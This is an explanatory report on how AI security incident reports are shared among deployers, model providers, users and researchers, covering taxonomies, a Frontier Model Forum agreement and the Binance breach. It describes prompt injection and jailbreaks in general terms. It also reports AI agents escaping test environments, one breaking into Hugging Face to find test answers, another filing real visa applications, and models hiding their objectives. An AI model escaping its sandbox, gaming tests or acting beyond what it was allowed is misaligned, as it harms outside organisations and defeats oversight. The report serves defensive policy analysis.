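# Sharing AI security incident reports: the interests of companies, model providers, users and researchers

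## What an AI security incident report contains and who can receive it

An AI security incident report describes an attack on an AI system. It covers what the attacker targeted, how the attack worked, what harm followed and whether other systems have the same weakness. Companies write these reports for their own staff, and sometimes for suppliers, customers, competitors, authorities or the public. Standards for the reports are recent, and those involved disagree about who should see which parts.

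Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service assistant on a language model rented from another company. An attacker emails the assistant commands hidden in the text, a technique called prompt injection. The assistant follows them and sends out other customers' order records. The retailer has the logs and knows which records were sent. The model's maker can check whether the same attack works against its other clients' systems. Some of the retailer's customers have since had calls from fraudsters who knew what they had bought. A university researcher tried the technique on a similar assistant months earlier and understands why it works. Each of the four lacks information that another has, and each has reasons to withhold some of what it knows. The central question of AI incident reporting is what they should tell one another and what they may reasonably keep to themselves.

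### Incidents, vulnerabilities and near misses

An AI security incident is an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of legal rights. Confidentiality means that information stays with those authorised to have it, integrity means that it stays accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised users can reach the system when they need it. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a case in which someone allegedly fed fraudulent prompts to AIXBT, an AI trading agent, and the agent transferred 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet. The post contrasts such attacks with accidents, such as when a British traffic camera misread the text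 on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate and officials fined an unrelated person. This was an AI incident but not a security incident, because nobody attacked the system.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. In *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents*, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) give the example of a company that lets outside software send its model unlimited queries, so a rival could collect enough answers to train a copy. Their draft definition of an incident covered systems "actually or potentially affected", which also let in vulnerabilities and the results of red-teaming (attacks that testers stage to find flaws). They added that a stricter wording might be better in the long run. The stricter wording is more useful here because a company that reports an incident admits a loss, not just a weakness.

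A near miss is an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. For example, AI agents might run for a week in a test environment that staff believe is sealed but that has a working internet connection, which no agent happens to use.

In a control incident, an AI agent (a model connected to tools it can use to act) breaks through limits its operator set, without anyone telling it to. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a case that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

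### The AI system as target and as source

The term "control incident" comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance published in October 2026 by three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their full term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI. The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or a body of information is the target.

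Their definition of a control incident requires the AI's action to be "uninstructed". If an attacker hijacks an agent by prompt injection, or has planted a hidden trigger in the model, the agencies treat whatever the agent then does as instructed, and they do not count the attack as the primary cause of a control incident. The retailer's assistant was therefore the target of an AI security incident, even though it sent the records out itself. By contrast, the model that filed the visa applications had no attacker behind it. A control incident also need not involve computer intrusion. The agencies mention unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and the movement of physical machinery.

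The two categories overlap when an agent breaks into someone else's system. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the companies that said their models had escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked real organisations. It adds that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred.

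The distinction between source and target matters little to the organisation that was attacked. US law and NIST define a cybersecurity incident as an event that jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system. The definition applies whether the intruder was a criminal, a hijacked agent or an agent that nobody had directed. In each case the company has to close the same security hole and find out what the intruder copied, so it calls them all security incidents. It usually cannot tell which kind of intruder was responsible, because its logs show the incoming connections, while the agent's operator holds the instructions that the agent received. An accurate report of the break-in therefore needs evidence from both the company and the operator.

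### The parties and the supply chain

Four groups have a stake in these reports. "Industry" here means deployers, the companies that build AI into their products or run it in their own operations, like the retailer. Model providers train AI models and supply them to others. Users are the people and customer organisations that rely on a system someone else runs. Affected outsiders are in a similar position, but they are harmed by a system they never chose to use, as the State Department might have been. Researchers look for flaws and study how attacks work, whether in universities, in security firms or on their own.

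A supply chain connects these groups. A provider uses training data to produce a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Code turns the weights into a working program, a deployer builds an application around it, and users work with the application. Developers reuse material at every stage, downloading public datasets, adapting models that others have trained and importing free software libraries. Bieringer and colleagues point out that each of these can introduce a vulnerability. Harm tends to appear at the user's end, but its cause may lie several steps earlier, in a dataset the deployer has never seen.

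One organisation can hold several roles. Anthropic both provided and operated the model that filed the visa applications. A bank that adapts a freely available model for its staff is a deployer, but it has also altered the weights, so it alone can answer some of the questions that would otherwise go to the provider. A company with both roles can have conflicting interests, because as a deployer it wants early warning from its suppliers, but as a provider it may hesitate to warn its own customers.

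### What a full report asks for

Software security has long had a common catalogue of flaws, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. Bieringer and colleagues argue that it suits AI models poorly. The general weaknesses of these models are often already well known, but defenders lack detail on how attackers exploit them in practice, which depends on the particular model, its training and its surroundings. Companies often treat this information as a business asset. To address this, the 2024 paper called for a reporting scheme that would take account of the interests of "industry, providers, users, and researchers", and for a discussion of what organisations could feasibly share internally and externally.

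To build the taxonomy, the researchers asked twelve industry experts what they wanted it to include and compared the answers with existing incident databases and with model cards, the standard documents in which providers describe their models. Four of the researchers refined a draft through repeated discussions. Three of them then tested it on incidents from existing databases and fixed the faults they found. The original experts and some additional ones then commented on the result. The researchers count 26 questions in the first version, but the printed form has 30 numbered fields, including an identification number and a comment box. The table below groups the fields; its last column is an inference from the supply chain and not part of the taxonomy.

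| Part of the report | What the form asks for | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Reporter, organisation, date | Whoever files the report |
| Model | Type, exact version, full specification (if possible the weights) | Model provider |
| Supply chain | Datasets, base model, software libraries and any changes to them | Provider, and deployer for its own changes |
| Use | Stage of the life cycle, intended use, actual use, system prompt | Deployer |
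| Attack | Test finding or real exploit, root cause, intent, attack type, target | Deployer for the events; provider or researcher for the cause |
| Access and defences | Who could reach the model and data, security measures, fail-safes | Deployer and provider |
| Consequences | Rules broken, harm, effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability | Users and affected outsiders for the harm; deployer for the rest |
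| Generalisation | Whether other AI systems could be at risk | Provider and researchers |

The root cause field records the design choice or property that made the attack possible, rather than the particular event. In the copied-model example, it is the lack of a limit on queries. The system prompt is the standing instruction that a deployer gives a language model before any user input. The entry on defences should record how a defence failed as well as what it was. In the paper's sample entry, developers had hardened a model against attacks that make a small change to each value in the input. The attacker measured and limited the change in a different way, so the defence worked as designed but did not stop the attack. Another company with the same defence would learn much more from that entry than from a bare statement that an attack succeeded.

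Half of the twelve experts wanted a report to include the type of model, and half wanted evidence of malicious intent. Three asked whether the incident could affect other systems, two asked about the supply chain, and one asked for the system prompt. All of them worked in AI red-teaming, the security industry or AI governance, so the list of questions probably reflects the needs of people who write and analyse reports better than the needs of people harmed by an incident. Bieringer and colleagues concede that 26 questions may be a burden. They describe the list as an ideal rather than a minimum, allow reporters to skip any question or stay anonymous, and suggest copying much of the technical information from model cards. They also acknowledge that making reports detailed enough for others to reproduce an attack can conflict with protecting trade secrets.

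Their survey of nine existing collections, as they stood in June 2024, found little of this information available. The OECD's incident monitor and Huntr, a platform for reporting flaws, each held more than 1,000 entries, and the AI Incident Database held 691, but most of the collections drew on research papers and news stories. Only three contained incidents that a reader could reproduce. Only one was based on anonymous reports, and it had 32 entries. Most of these databases therefore miss attacks that no journalist or researcher hears about, and the entries seldom show whether the same method would work on another system.

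The 2026 revision of the taxonomy separates vulnerability reports from incident reports, and it has become the basis of a standard at ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI's work on AI incidents also extends beyond security. Its *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026) defines a short record that any organisation can use to announce where it keeps incident information and how others can get access. ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container* (2026) provides a general form, derived largely from OECD work, with 30 fields, most of them optional. The form has fields for severity, harm and intent, but none for the type of attack or the defences in place. While drafting the framework, ETSI's committee found that people concerned with AI safety needed different information from those concerned with AI security, and the series lists a separate "Security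 Container" as its third part. *When it comes to AI incidents* explains that a separate container is needed because a security team has to judge how easily an attacker could repeat the method and how many attackers already know it.

The 2024 taxonomy has two gaps that have since become more serious. It leaves out offensive AI, meaning the use of AI to attack something else, and it has no settled way to describe a system made of several models. A company could use it to report that someone had hijacked its agent, but would need a different form to report that its agent had broken into someone else's network unprompted.

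### Who can receive a report

The narrowest audience for a report is the reporter's own colleagues. These are the engineers who must fix the system and the lawyers and managers who decide what happens next. They can usually see everything, including logs and the system prompt.

The next recipients are the organisations directly above and below the reporter in the supply chain. The retailer can send its model provider the exact email that fooled the assistant, and the provider can warn its other clients without naming the retailer. Companies also receive reports from outside, sometimes from people with whom they have no contract. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to set up a channel for affected third parties to report what they have seen, and in their list of reporting steps they put coordinating with those parties before notifying the government and publishing.

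Peers are companies in the same position, often competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes one arrangement for sharing among peers. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous model capabilities, and recipients may use it only for safety and security. A deployer such as the retailer is not part of this arrangement.

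An authority may be a cybersecurity agency or a regulator, and the law sometimes requires a company to notify it. The public is the widest audience. A published report is available to every deployer with the same weakness and every user who may have been harmed, but also to attackers at the same time. Reports normally contain less detail as the audience grows. Colleagues may need the full text of the malicious email, while customers mainly need to know that their order records have leaked and what to do.

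The same facts can also serve different purposes, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange among companies, researchers and governments, meant to help all sides learn. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition, and is normally required by law. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it while the event is still under way. The retailer is responding to the incident when it switches off its assistant, reporting it when it notifies a regulator, and sharing information when it warns other retailers about the hidden commands.

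This division matters most for near misses. The Forum would generally leave them to voluntary sharing, arguing that a duty to report every anomaly would obscure the serious cases and discourage companies from talking freely. Its members are also the companies that such a duty would bind, and under a voluntary system they decide which near misses to share. Hoefer stresses the value of collecting near misses because a series of them, unlike a single accident, can show what almost fails repeatedly, though no single company is likely to see the whole series.

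## Companies that run AI systems: warnings from others, silence about themselves

A company that runs an AI system benefits most from reports that other companies write. If one retailer explains how an attacker used an email to hijack its assistant, a second retailer can test its own assistant the same afternoon without disclosing anything itself. The first retailer spends staff time on the report and may lose customers because of it, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors. A company can therefore sincerely want more sharing in its industry and still say very little about its own incidents.

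### Why a deployer would share

A security team can defend against only some of the many possible attacks on AI systems, and reports of real incidents show which ones criminals use. These reports are also useful to companies that run different models. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that most known weaknesses of AI are not specific to one model. An evasion attack, in which someone alters an input so that the model misjudges it, may work on any model that accepts inputs. A bank's report can therefore help a retailer if it explains the method of attack.

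People who work on AI security rate incident sharing highly. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The participants ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among all the priorities they considered, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for firms that sell security testing and monitoring, and they disclose that several of the recommendations could bring those firms business, though sharing is not among the examples they list. The ranking reflects what a small group of specialists wants for the field, and a single deployer has different things to weigh when deciding whether to report its own incident.

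A deployer also needs its model provider's help. The retailer can filter incoming emails or cut off the assistant's access to order records, but it cannot retrain a model it rents, so it has to ask the provider for a repair. The provider may reply, sometimes correctly, that the retailer set up its application badly. Bieringer and colleagues list vulnerability ownership as an unsolved problem in AI security reporting, because it is often unclear which company in the chain has to fix a vulnerability. A provider would find the same complaint harder to dismiss from five deployers than from one, so deployers have a reason to tell each other about incidents.

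Insurers, auditors and large customers know that every company comes under attack, so they want to know whether a deployer noticed and what it did next. A dated record of the incident and the repairs is the most direct evidence the deployer can offer. A company that has suffered a serious breach may also pay outsiders to check its work. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of the company's own AI tools in the attack. The exchange then hired three security firms, Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains, to review its procedures, according to *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026).

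A company that tells others quickly can even recover some of its losses. Binance asked other organisations in the cryptocurrency business to freeze stolen assets, and they froze about $2.85 billion. SecurityWeek's *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026) reports that the FBI later seized more than $1.2 billion of the stolen cryptocurrency. The two sums may overlap, and the FBI might have traced some of the money unaided. But the other organisations could freeze the assets only once they knew which transfers were unauthorised. Few deployers will have such a strong financial reason to tell others about an incident, because a company cannot freeze leaked order records.

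### Why it would keep quiet

The most obvious fear is that customers will leave. Binance had suspended withdrawals during the attack. In the 46 hours after it allowed them again, customers took out $5.2 billion more than they put in, according to *바이낸스, 도난 토큰 98% 메웠지만…출금 재개 46시간 동안 52억 달러 순유출* (채, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree. The figure shows how fast customers can leave, but it is little help in judging the effect of disclosure, because they already knew about the theft and had just spent days unable to reach their money. Much of the outflow also came before Binance explained how the hackers had got in. Research on share prices after breaches, which a later section covers, tries to separate the losses caused by an incident from those caused by disclosing it.

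Lawyers worry about what a company admits in a report. A useful account of an incident usually includes the warning signs that staff missed, and a customer who sues will look for those. Regulators read these accounts too. *Binance faces top regulator review over governance after $6.3B heist* (The News International, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's Financial Services Regulatory Authority, Binance's main regulator, has opened a review of the exchange's governance, outsourcing and custody of customers' assets. A theft of that size would have brought a review whatever Binance published, but a deployer's own report may start the investigation of a smaller incident that nobody outside the company has noticed.

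A deployer's contract with its model provider may also restrict what it can publish about the provider's product, and its contracts with customers may require it to keep their data confidential. The logs of a prompt injection attack often contain both kinds of information. If the deployer names the model, it risks a dispute with a supplier it depends on, but without the name, other users of the same model may not realise that the warning applies to them.

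A detailed report also exposes how the deployer built its system. In conventional software, a company can often show outsiders the faulty code and keep the rest private. Bieringer and colleagues argue that this is much harder with AI, because attacks work through confidential data and models. To explain why the email worked, the retailer might have to publish its system prompt and a list of the databases the assistant can reach. A competitor could copy the design, and a second attacker could use the list to choose a target.

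These are mostly arguments against publication, and they are weaker against confidential reports. A retailer does not lose customers by sending its model provider a malicious email to examine. It can also warn other retailers anonymously without revealing its system prompt or how many records it lost. A deployer that tells nobody has usually either treated reasons for not telling the public as reasons for not telling its provider or peers, or is unaware that it had an incident.

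### Incidents that nobody records

The retailer's staff could easily overlook the attack on its assistant. When a customer complains about a suspicious call, the service desk treats it as ordinary fraud. The team that maintains the assistant sees some odd replies in the logs and files them as a quality problem, since language models produce odd replies every day. The security team looks for malware and stolen passwords and finds neither, because the assistant used its own valid access to fetch the records and sent them through its normal email account. Each team has seen only part of the attack, and none has opened an incident file.

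Unclear responsibility makes this more likely. Security staff may assume that the people who built the AI system are handling the weaknesses specific to AI, while the builders may assume that the security team handles anything involving an attacker. Each assumption is reasonable, since conventional security training covers little about manipulating a model through its inputs, and few data scientists have had to preserve evidence for an investigation.

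Even a team that suspects an attack may be unable to prove one. Failing to reproduce the leak does not rule out an attack, because a language model can respond differently to the same email and the provider may have updated the model since. If the problem began with poisoned training data (examples an attacker planted to teach the model harmful behavior), a company that the deployer has never dealt with may hold the evidence. Investigators under pressure to close the case can restrict the assistant's access and record a "configuration error". The repair may be sound, but the record will not help anyone who later searches for attacks on AI.

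Employees also have personal reasons to stay quiet. Ori Segal, the chief executive of the security company Cybore, describes one in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Hackers often pose as recruiters and ask a software engineer to download a test assignment. An engineer who later becomes suspicious can report it only by admitting to having interviewed for another job on a company laptop. Segal says he has no information that this happened at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake, and expects disclosure to "arrive late and incomplete" until they do. Cybore sells a product that watches video calls for suspicious activity, so Segal stands to gain from concern about fake interviews, but companies can make the promise he recommends without buying anything. The same reasoning applies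 to an employee who pasted confidential files into a chatbot the company had banned.

### What the surveys can tell

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, was an early attempt to find incidents that had never become public. It combined earlier reports with new ones from practitioners to produce the anonymous collection of 32 incidents mentioned earlier. Many of the incidents resulted from a failure to follow established good practice in security and privacy, which suggests that deployers could have prevented a fair number of them without new research. People were willing to talk because they were anonymous, but anonymity also limited what others could do with their answers. Bieringer and colleagues do not list the collection among those whose incidents a reader could reproduce. Because it contains only 32 cases, all volunteered, it also cannot show how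 common such attacks are.

Later surveys asked more companies, though firms that sell security products and services paid for the best-known ones. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, surveyed 250 IT leaders for its *AI Threat Landscape Report* (2025). Of these, 74% said their organisation had definitely had an AI breach in 2024, and 45% said it had chosen not to report an AI-related security incident because of worries about its reputation. In the same survey, 76% described a continuing internal debate about which team should control AI security.

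IBM, which also sells security services, reported a much lower figure for breaches. For its *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Only 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% did not know whether one had occurred. Of those that reported one, 97% lacked proper controls on access to their AI systems.

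The 74% and 13% figures are too far apart to average. Every organisation in IBM's sample had already suffered a breach of some kind, so IBM's figure would be expected to exceed the figure for companies in general. The most likely explanation for the gap is that respondents meant different things by an AI breach. An IT leader who counts every malicious file found in a downloaded model will report far more breaches than one who counts only thefts of data through an AI application. Neither survey shows what share of all companies has had an AI security incident.

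HiddenLayer's figure on silence also needs care, because respondents may have understood "did not report" differently. One IT leader might use it for an incident the company disclosed to its supplier and insurer but not to the press. Another might mean that the company ignored a legal duty to notify a regulator. The 45% also leaves out every incident that nobody recognised. Still, a striking number of respondents admitted to silence and gave reputation as the reason, which fits companies' incentives. The figure is decent evidence that withholding is common, but a poor measure of its exact frequency.

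### The theft from Binance

Binance gave an unusually detailed public account of an attack that passed through a company's own AI tool. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the exchange's report of 3 November at length. In June 2026 an engineer on the team that maintains Binance's wallets (the accounts that hold its cryptocurrency) clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Apple computers. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned what jobs the engineer and some colleagues did. In September a second engineer went through two rounds of interviews for a fake job and downloaded an "assignment" containing malicious code onto a work computer.

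On 20 October, the attackers used the AI tool on the second engineer's computer to take over the computers of the first engineer and of a third, who also worked on wallets. On the first engineer's machine they found a credential that let its holder install programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later they used it to install a program that began emptying the wallets. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), Binance began investigating after an internal alert about large transfers. This suggests that nobody had noticed the misuse of the AI tool during those nine days, when stopping it might have prevented the theft.

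Binance published its account in stages. Its *Security Incident Update*, released early on 30 October, a few hours after the last unauthorised transfer, put the loss at about $6.3 billion. In it, Binance said the attack might involve an engineer's compromised laptop and promised to cover all losses, but did not mention an AI tool. The company may not yet have known that one was involved, since it described the finding as preliminary and promised a full technical account once it had verified the facts. Four days later it listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods and said it had rebuilt the tool and the controls on who could use it.

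Neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne, in their summaries of the November report, identifies the tool, the model behind it or its supplier, or explains how someone with access to one engineer's computer could use it to take over two others. Perhaps the tool had permission to run commands on colleagues' machines, and the attackers gave it orders under the engineer's name. They might instead have planted instructions that the colleagues' AI assistants followed, or exploited a software bug unrelated to AI. Another deployer would have to narrow permissions in the first case, defend against prompt injection in the second and install a software update in the third. Binance rebuilt the access controls, which suggests that permissions were the problem but does not rule out the alternatives.

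The account gave customers what they most needed, the size of the loss and a promise of repayment. Other companies learned enough about the fake interviews and the tampered download to warn their own engineers. Segal's advice to run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards) follows from those details. The Jerusalem Post quotes Segal as calling the AI tool the only new element in the attack. Other companies learned that an AI tool can be involved in such an attack, but little about how to prevent it.

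The account also served Binance's interests. It stressed the attackers' skill and said the company had already blocked 57 suspected North Korean attacks that year. The FBI blames a North Korean group for the theft, and North Korea denies it. Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra drew attention to the limits companies place on what employees can download and run on work laptops, a less flattering subject. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a company writing about its own failure will naturally emphasize the attackers' strength, which is one reason to have outside firms review the same events.

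Binance is a poor guide to how deployers usually behave, because it could not have hidden the theft. Cryptocurrency transfers appear on public ledgers, and millions of customers noticed that they could not withdraw their money. Binance could have kept quiet about the AI tool, since the ledgers did not show its involvement. It disclosed that the tool was involved, but apparently not how. A deployer whose assistant leaks a few thousand records faces much less pressure to disclose either.

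### What a deployer would tell each audience

A company that took both sets of arguments seriously would start with its own staff, since nobody can report an incident the company has not recorded. It would name one team to receive every suspected AI incident, including any that turn out to be ordinary errors, and it would make Segal's promise not to punish people who come forward. The table shows what the company could then tell each audience. It is an interpretation of the deployer's interests described above, not an existing standard.

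| Audience | What the deployer would tell | What it would hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | What happened, how to recognise it and whom to call; full logs and the system prompt for the investigators | The name of the employee who made the mistake |
| Its model provider | The exact malicious input, the model version and time, what the system did, and a request for a repair | Customers' personal data and unrelated parts of the application |
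| Its peers | The method, the warning signs, which defence failed and which worked | Its own name, the size of the loss and the system prompt |
| An authority | Whatever the law requires, who suffered harm, and evidence that could help to trace the attacker | Guesses about the cause, unless it labels them as guesses |
| The public | Whether an AI system was involved, who is affected, what they should do and what the company has repaired | Instructions that would let others repeat the attack |

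Deployers are least likely to report incidents to their peers. A deployer usually has contracts with its provider and customers, and the law may require it to notify an authority, but normally nothing obliges it to warn a competitor. It may also doubt that a competitor will keep its name secret. Bieringer and colleagues propose an independent third party to oversee AI security reporting and guide the organisations involved. Such a body could also remove a deployer's name before passing on a warning. Binance's warning could be very short. Other companies with internal AI tools need to know how the attackers got from one engineer's computer to two more, and which permission or flaw let them do it. Binance could explain this without identifying an engineer or describing its wallets.

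## Model providers: controlling the timing and content of disclosure

A model provider can know more about an attack than the company that suffered it. When a hidden command hijacks a retailer's AI assistant, the retailer sees one strange email, but the provider may find the same command in the traffic of dozens of other customers. The provider can also change the model for all of them at once. This gives it a fair claim to decide what the public hears and when, but it also decides what the public hears about its own failures.

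### What a provider gains by reporting

A provider can warn every customer who uses the affected model, including those whose staff noticed nothing. It can also answer questions that a deployer cannot, such as whether an update changed the model's behaviour or whether one attacker opened accounts under several names. But it cannot see the fraudsters' calls to the retailer's customers, and it sees nothing when a company runs downloaded weights on its own computers.

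Providers also gain trust by disclosing incidents. They ask customers to send them confidential data and governments to believe their safety tests. A provider that publishes an embarrassing incident gives both groups some reason to believe it when it later says that nothing has happened.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the solutions to the test. OpenAI (2026) published a first notice, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, before it had finished investigating. It wanted to help defenders understand the attack and to give people a better idea of what current models can do. Hugging Face had seen what the intruder did, but only OpenAI could identify the models responsible.

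### Reasons to wait

Early accounts of incidents are often wrong or misleading. In its first notice, OpenAI said that a "pre-release model" was involved, which readers could have understood as a product about to go on sale. A week later it added that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections are not failures if the company dates them, because a silent change would hide what it knew at the time. The Frontier Model Forum instead wants reporting deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, since a company that must name the root cause too early will either guess or struggle to comply. A company could satisfy both by issuing a short first notice that lists the cause as unknown.

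Publishing details can also help attackers. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, may work on several companies' models until each company has fixed its own. Sometimes the weakness is in a product that the provider uses but didn't make. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in JFrog's software, and publishing the technical details immediately would have put JFrog's other customers at risk. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog and helped it test fixes. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after an agreed time for repair.

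A full account of an incident is also useful to a provider's rivals. It can show them how the provider trains and tests its models and what its monitoring misses, and they do not have to share anything in return.

Finally, regulators and plaintiffs can use whatever a provider admits against it. The Forum says companies share less when they fear penalties or lawsuits, and it warns against arrangements in which sharing a finding triggers a duty to report it. The Forum is partly lobbying here, but it describes the incentive accurately.

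Some of these reasons last longer than others. The risk of error shrinks as investigators confirm the facts, and many technical details become less dangerous once users have installed the fix, but the fear of a lawsuit can last for years. If a provider is still silent after the fix is in place, it is more likely to be worried about lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity than about getting the facts wrong. Only the legal reason gives the provider much excuse for not informing the victim.

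### What a share offering changes

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must submit in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue if such a document misstates or omits an important fact, so Anthropic's lawyers have good reason to describe every serious risk and to check the company's blog posts and incident reports against the filing.

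*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that, because its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) could introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems or into the training of later models. It said the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. It added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

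The length of the list is weak evidence of candour. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a scholar of share offerings at the University of Florida, notes that companies going public commonly disclose many risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that the company played down the danger and tried to sound as much like a normal business as possible. Before the filing appeared, a commentary on The State of AI had predicted that blunt language would give plaintiffs' lawyers, short sellers and hostile senators a document to quote, while mild language would conflict with public statements by one of the company's own senior alignment researchers.

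Investors can learn from these warnings what might go wrong, but security teams cannot use them to check their own systems. The offering's effect on actual incident reports is harder to predict. It makes hiding a serious incident more dangerous, because people who bought shares before the news came out could sue. But an account that engineers might once have posted within a day may wait while lawyers decide how important it is to investors. A listed provider will probably disclose more of its large incidents but describe them less frankly. Anthropic has slightly more freedom than most companies because it is a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects. Its directors could cite that duty to defend a costly warning, though it does not oblige them to publish one.

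### The agreement among rival providers

A provider can avoid some of these drawbacks by sharing information only with its competitors, under contract. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to do this in March 2025. Lawyers had to do preparatory work first, because competitors that exchange information can break competition law and give away trade secrets. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that the voluntary agreement restricts sharing to the Forum's members.

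The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities: flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats: attempts to get into a frontier model or manipulate it, including who might be behind them and what technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern: a model's ability to cause harm on a large scale, for example by helping to make chemical or biological weapons, by hacking or by acting autonomously.

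None of the three mentions control incidents by name. A member whose agent broke into another company could report that its model had the necessary hacking skill, which is a capability of concern. The agreement much less clearly covers the lesson that staff ignored an alert, though a rival might find that more useful.

The Forum permits members to use the information they receive for nine purposes. They may use it to detect threats, monitor their systems, find and fix vulnerabilities, strengthen safeguards and prepare for incidents. They may also use it in model evaluations, safety research, internal policies and the safe development of models. Safe development includes generating training examples to close a known safety gap. Anthropic could use a collection of jailbreaks from Google to teach its model to refuse them, but could not use the same material to make the model a better programmer.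 The Forum does not explain how Google would detect such misuse.

The published evidence of results is thin. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses. Its later brief credits the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. Outsiders can check who belongs, what the agreement covers and what the Forum has published, but not how many warnings members exchanged, how quickly, or whether one member took much more than it gave, since the Forum gives no counts and names no cases. It could publish yearly totals for each category, and the usual delay between discovery and warning, without revealing any jailbreaks.

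According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests, one for the public, one for trusted experts and one that stays private. The Forum also plans to extend the sharing agreement, starting with other companies that develop frontier models. Deployers such as the retailer would have to wait for the further channels that the Forum says it may build with industry and governments.

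### Threat reports as public service and advertisement

Several providers publish threat reports, which describe how criminals and governments have misused their models. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025. Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and published the report two months later, after banning the accounts, notifying organisations that the group had attacked and contacting the authorities.

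Anthropic's report was a public service. Defenders had argued for years about when AI would carry out most of an attack, and only Anthropic had a record of the attackers' instructions to the model. The report was also good publicity, because readers learned that Claude could do most of the work of a team of hackers and that Anthropic was vigilant enough to catch the attackers. Anthropic, which sells AI for defence, also recommended using it.

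Some security researchers complained that the report lacked indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that a company can search for in its own logs. A company that feared it was among the targets could not use the report to find out. Anthropic could partly justify the omission because the attackers relied mostly on widely available tools, whose fingerprints do not identify a particular attacker. That justification does not cover the addresses the attackers worked from or the accounts they created. Anthropic may have given such details privately to the organisations it warned, but the complaint still holds for everyone else. Without these details, outsiders also had to take the 80 to 90% figure on trust.

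A provider can publish a report and share further details confidentially. The Forum says that, before its members signed the agreement, it briefed researchers at other companies on OpenAI's threat reports and on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published. A provider could similarly send indicators to security teams while publishing an account of the incident.

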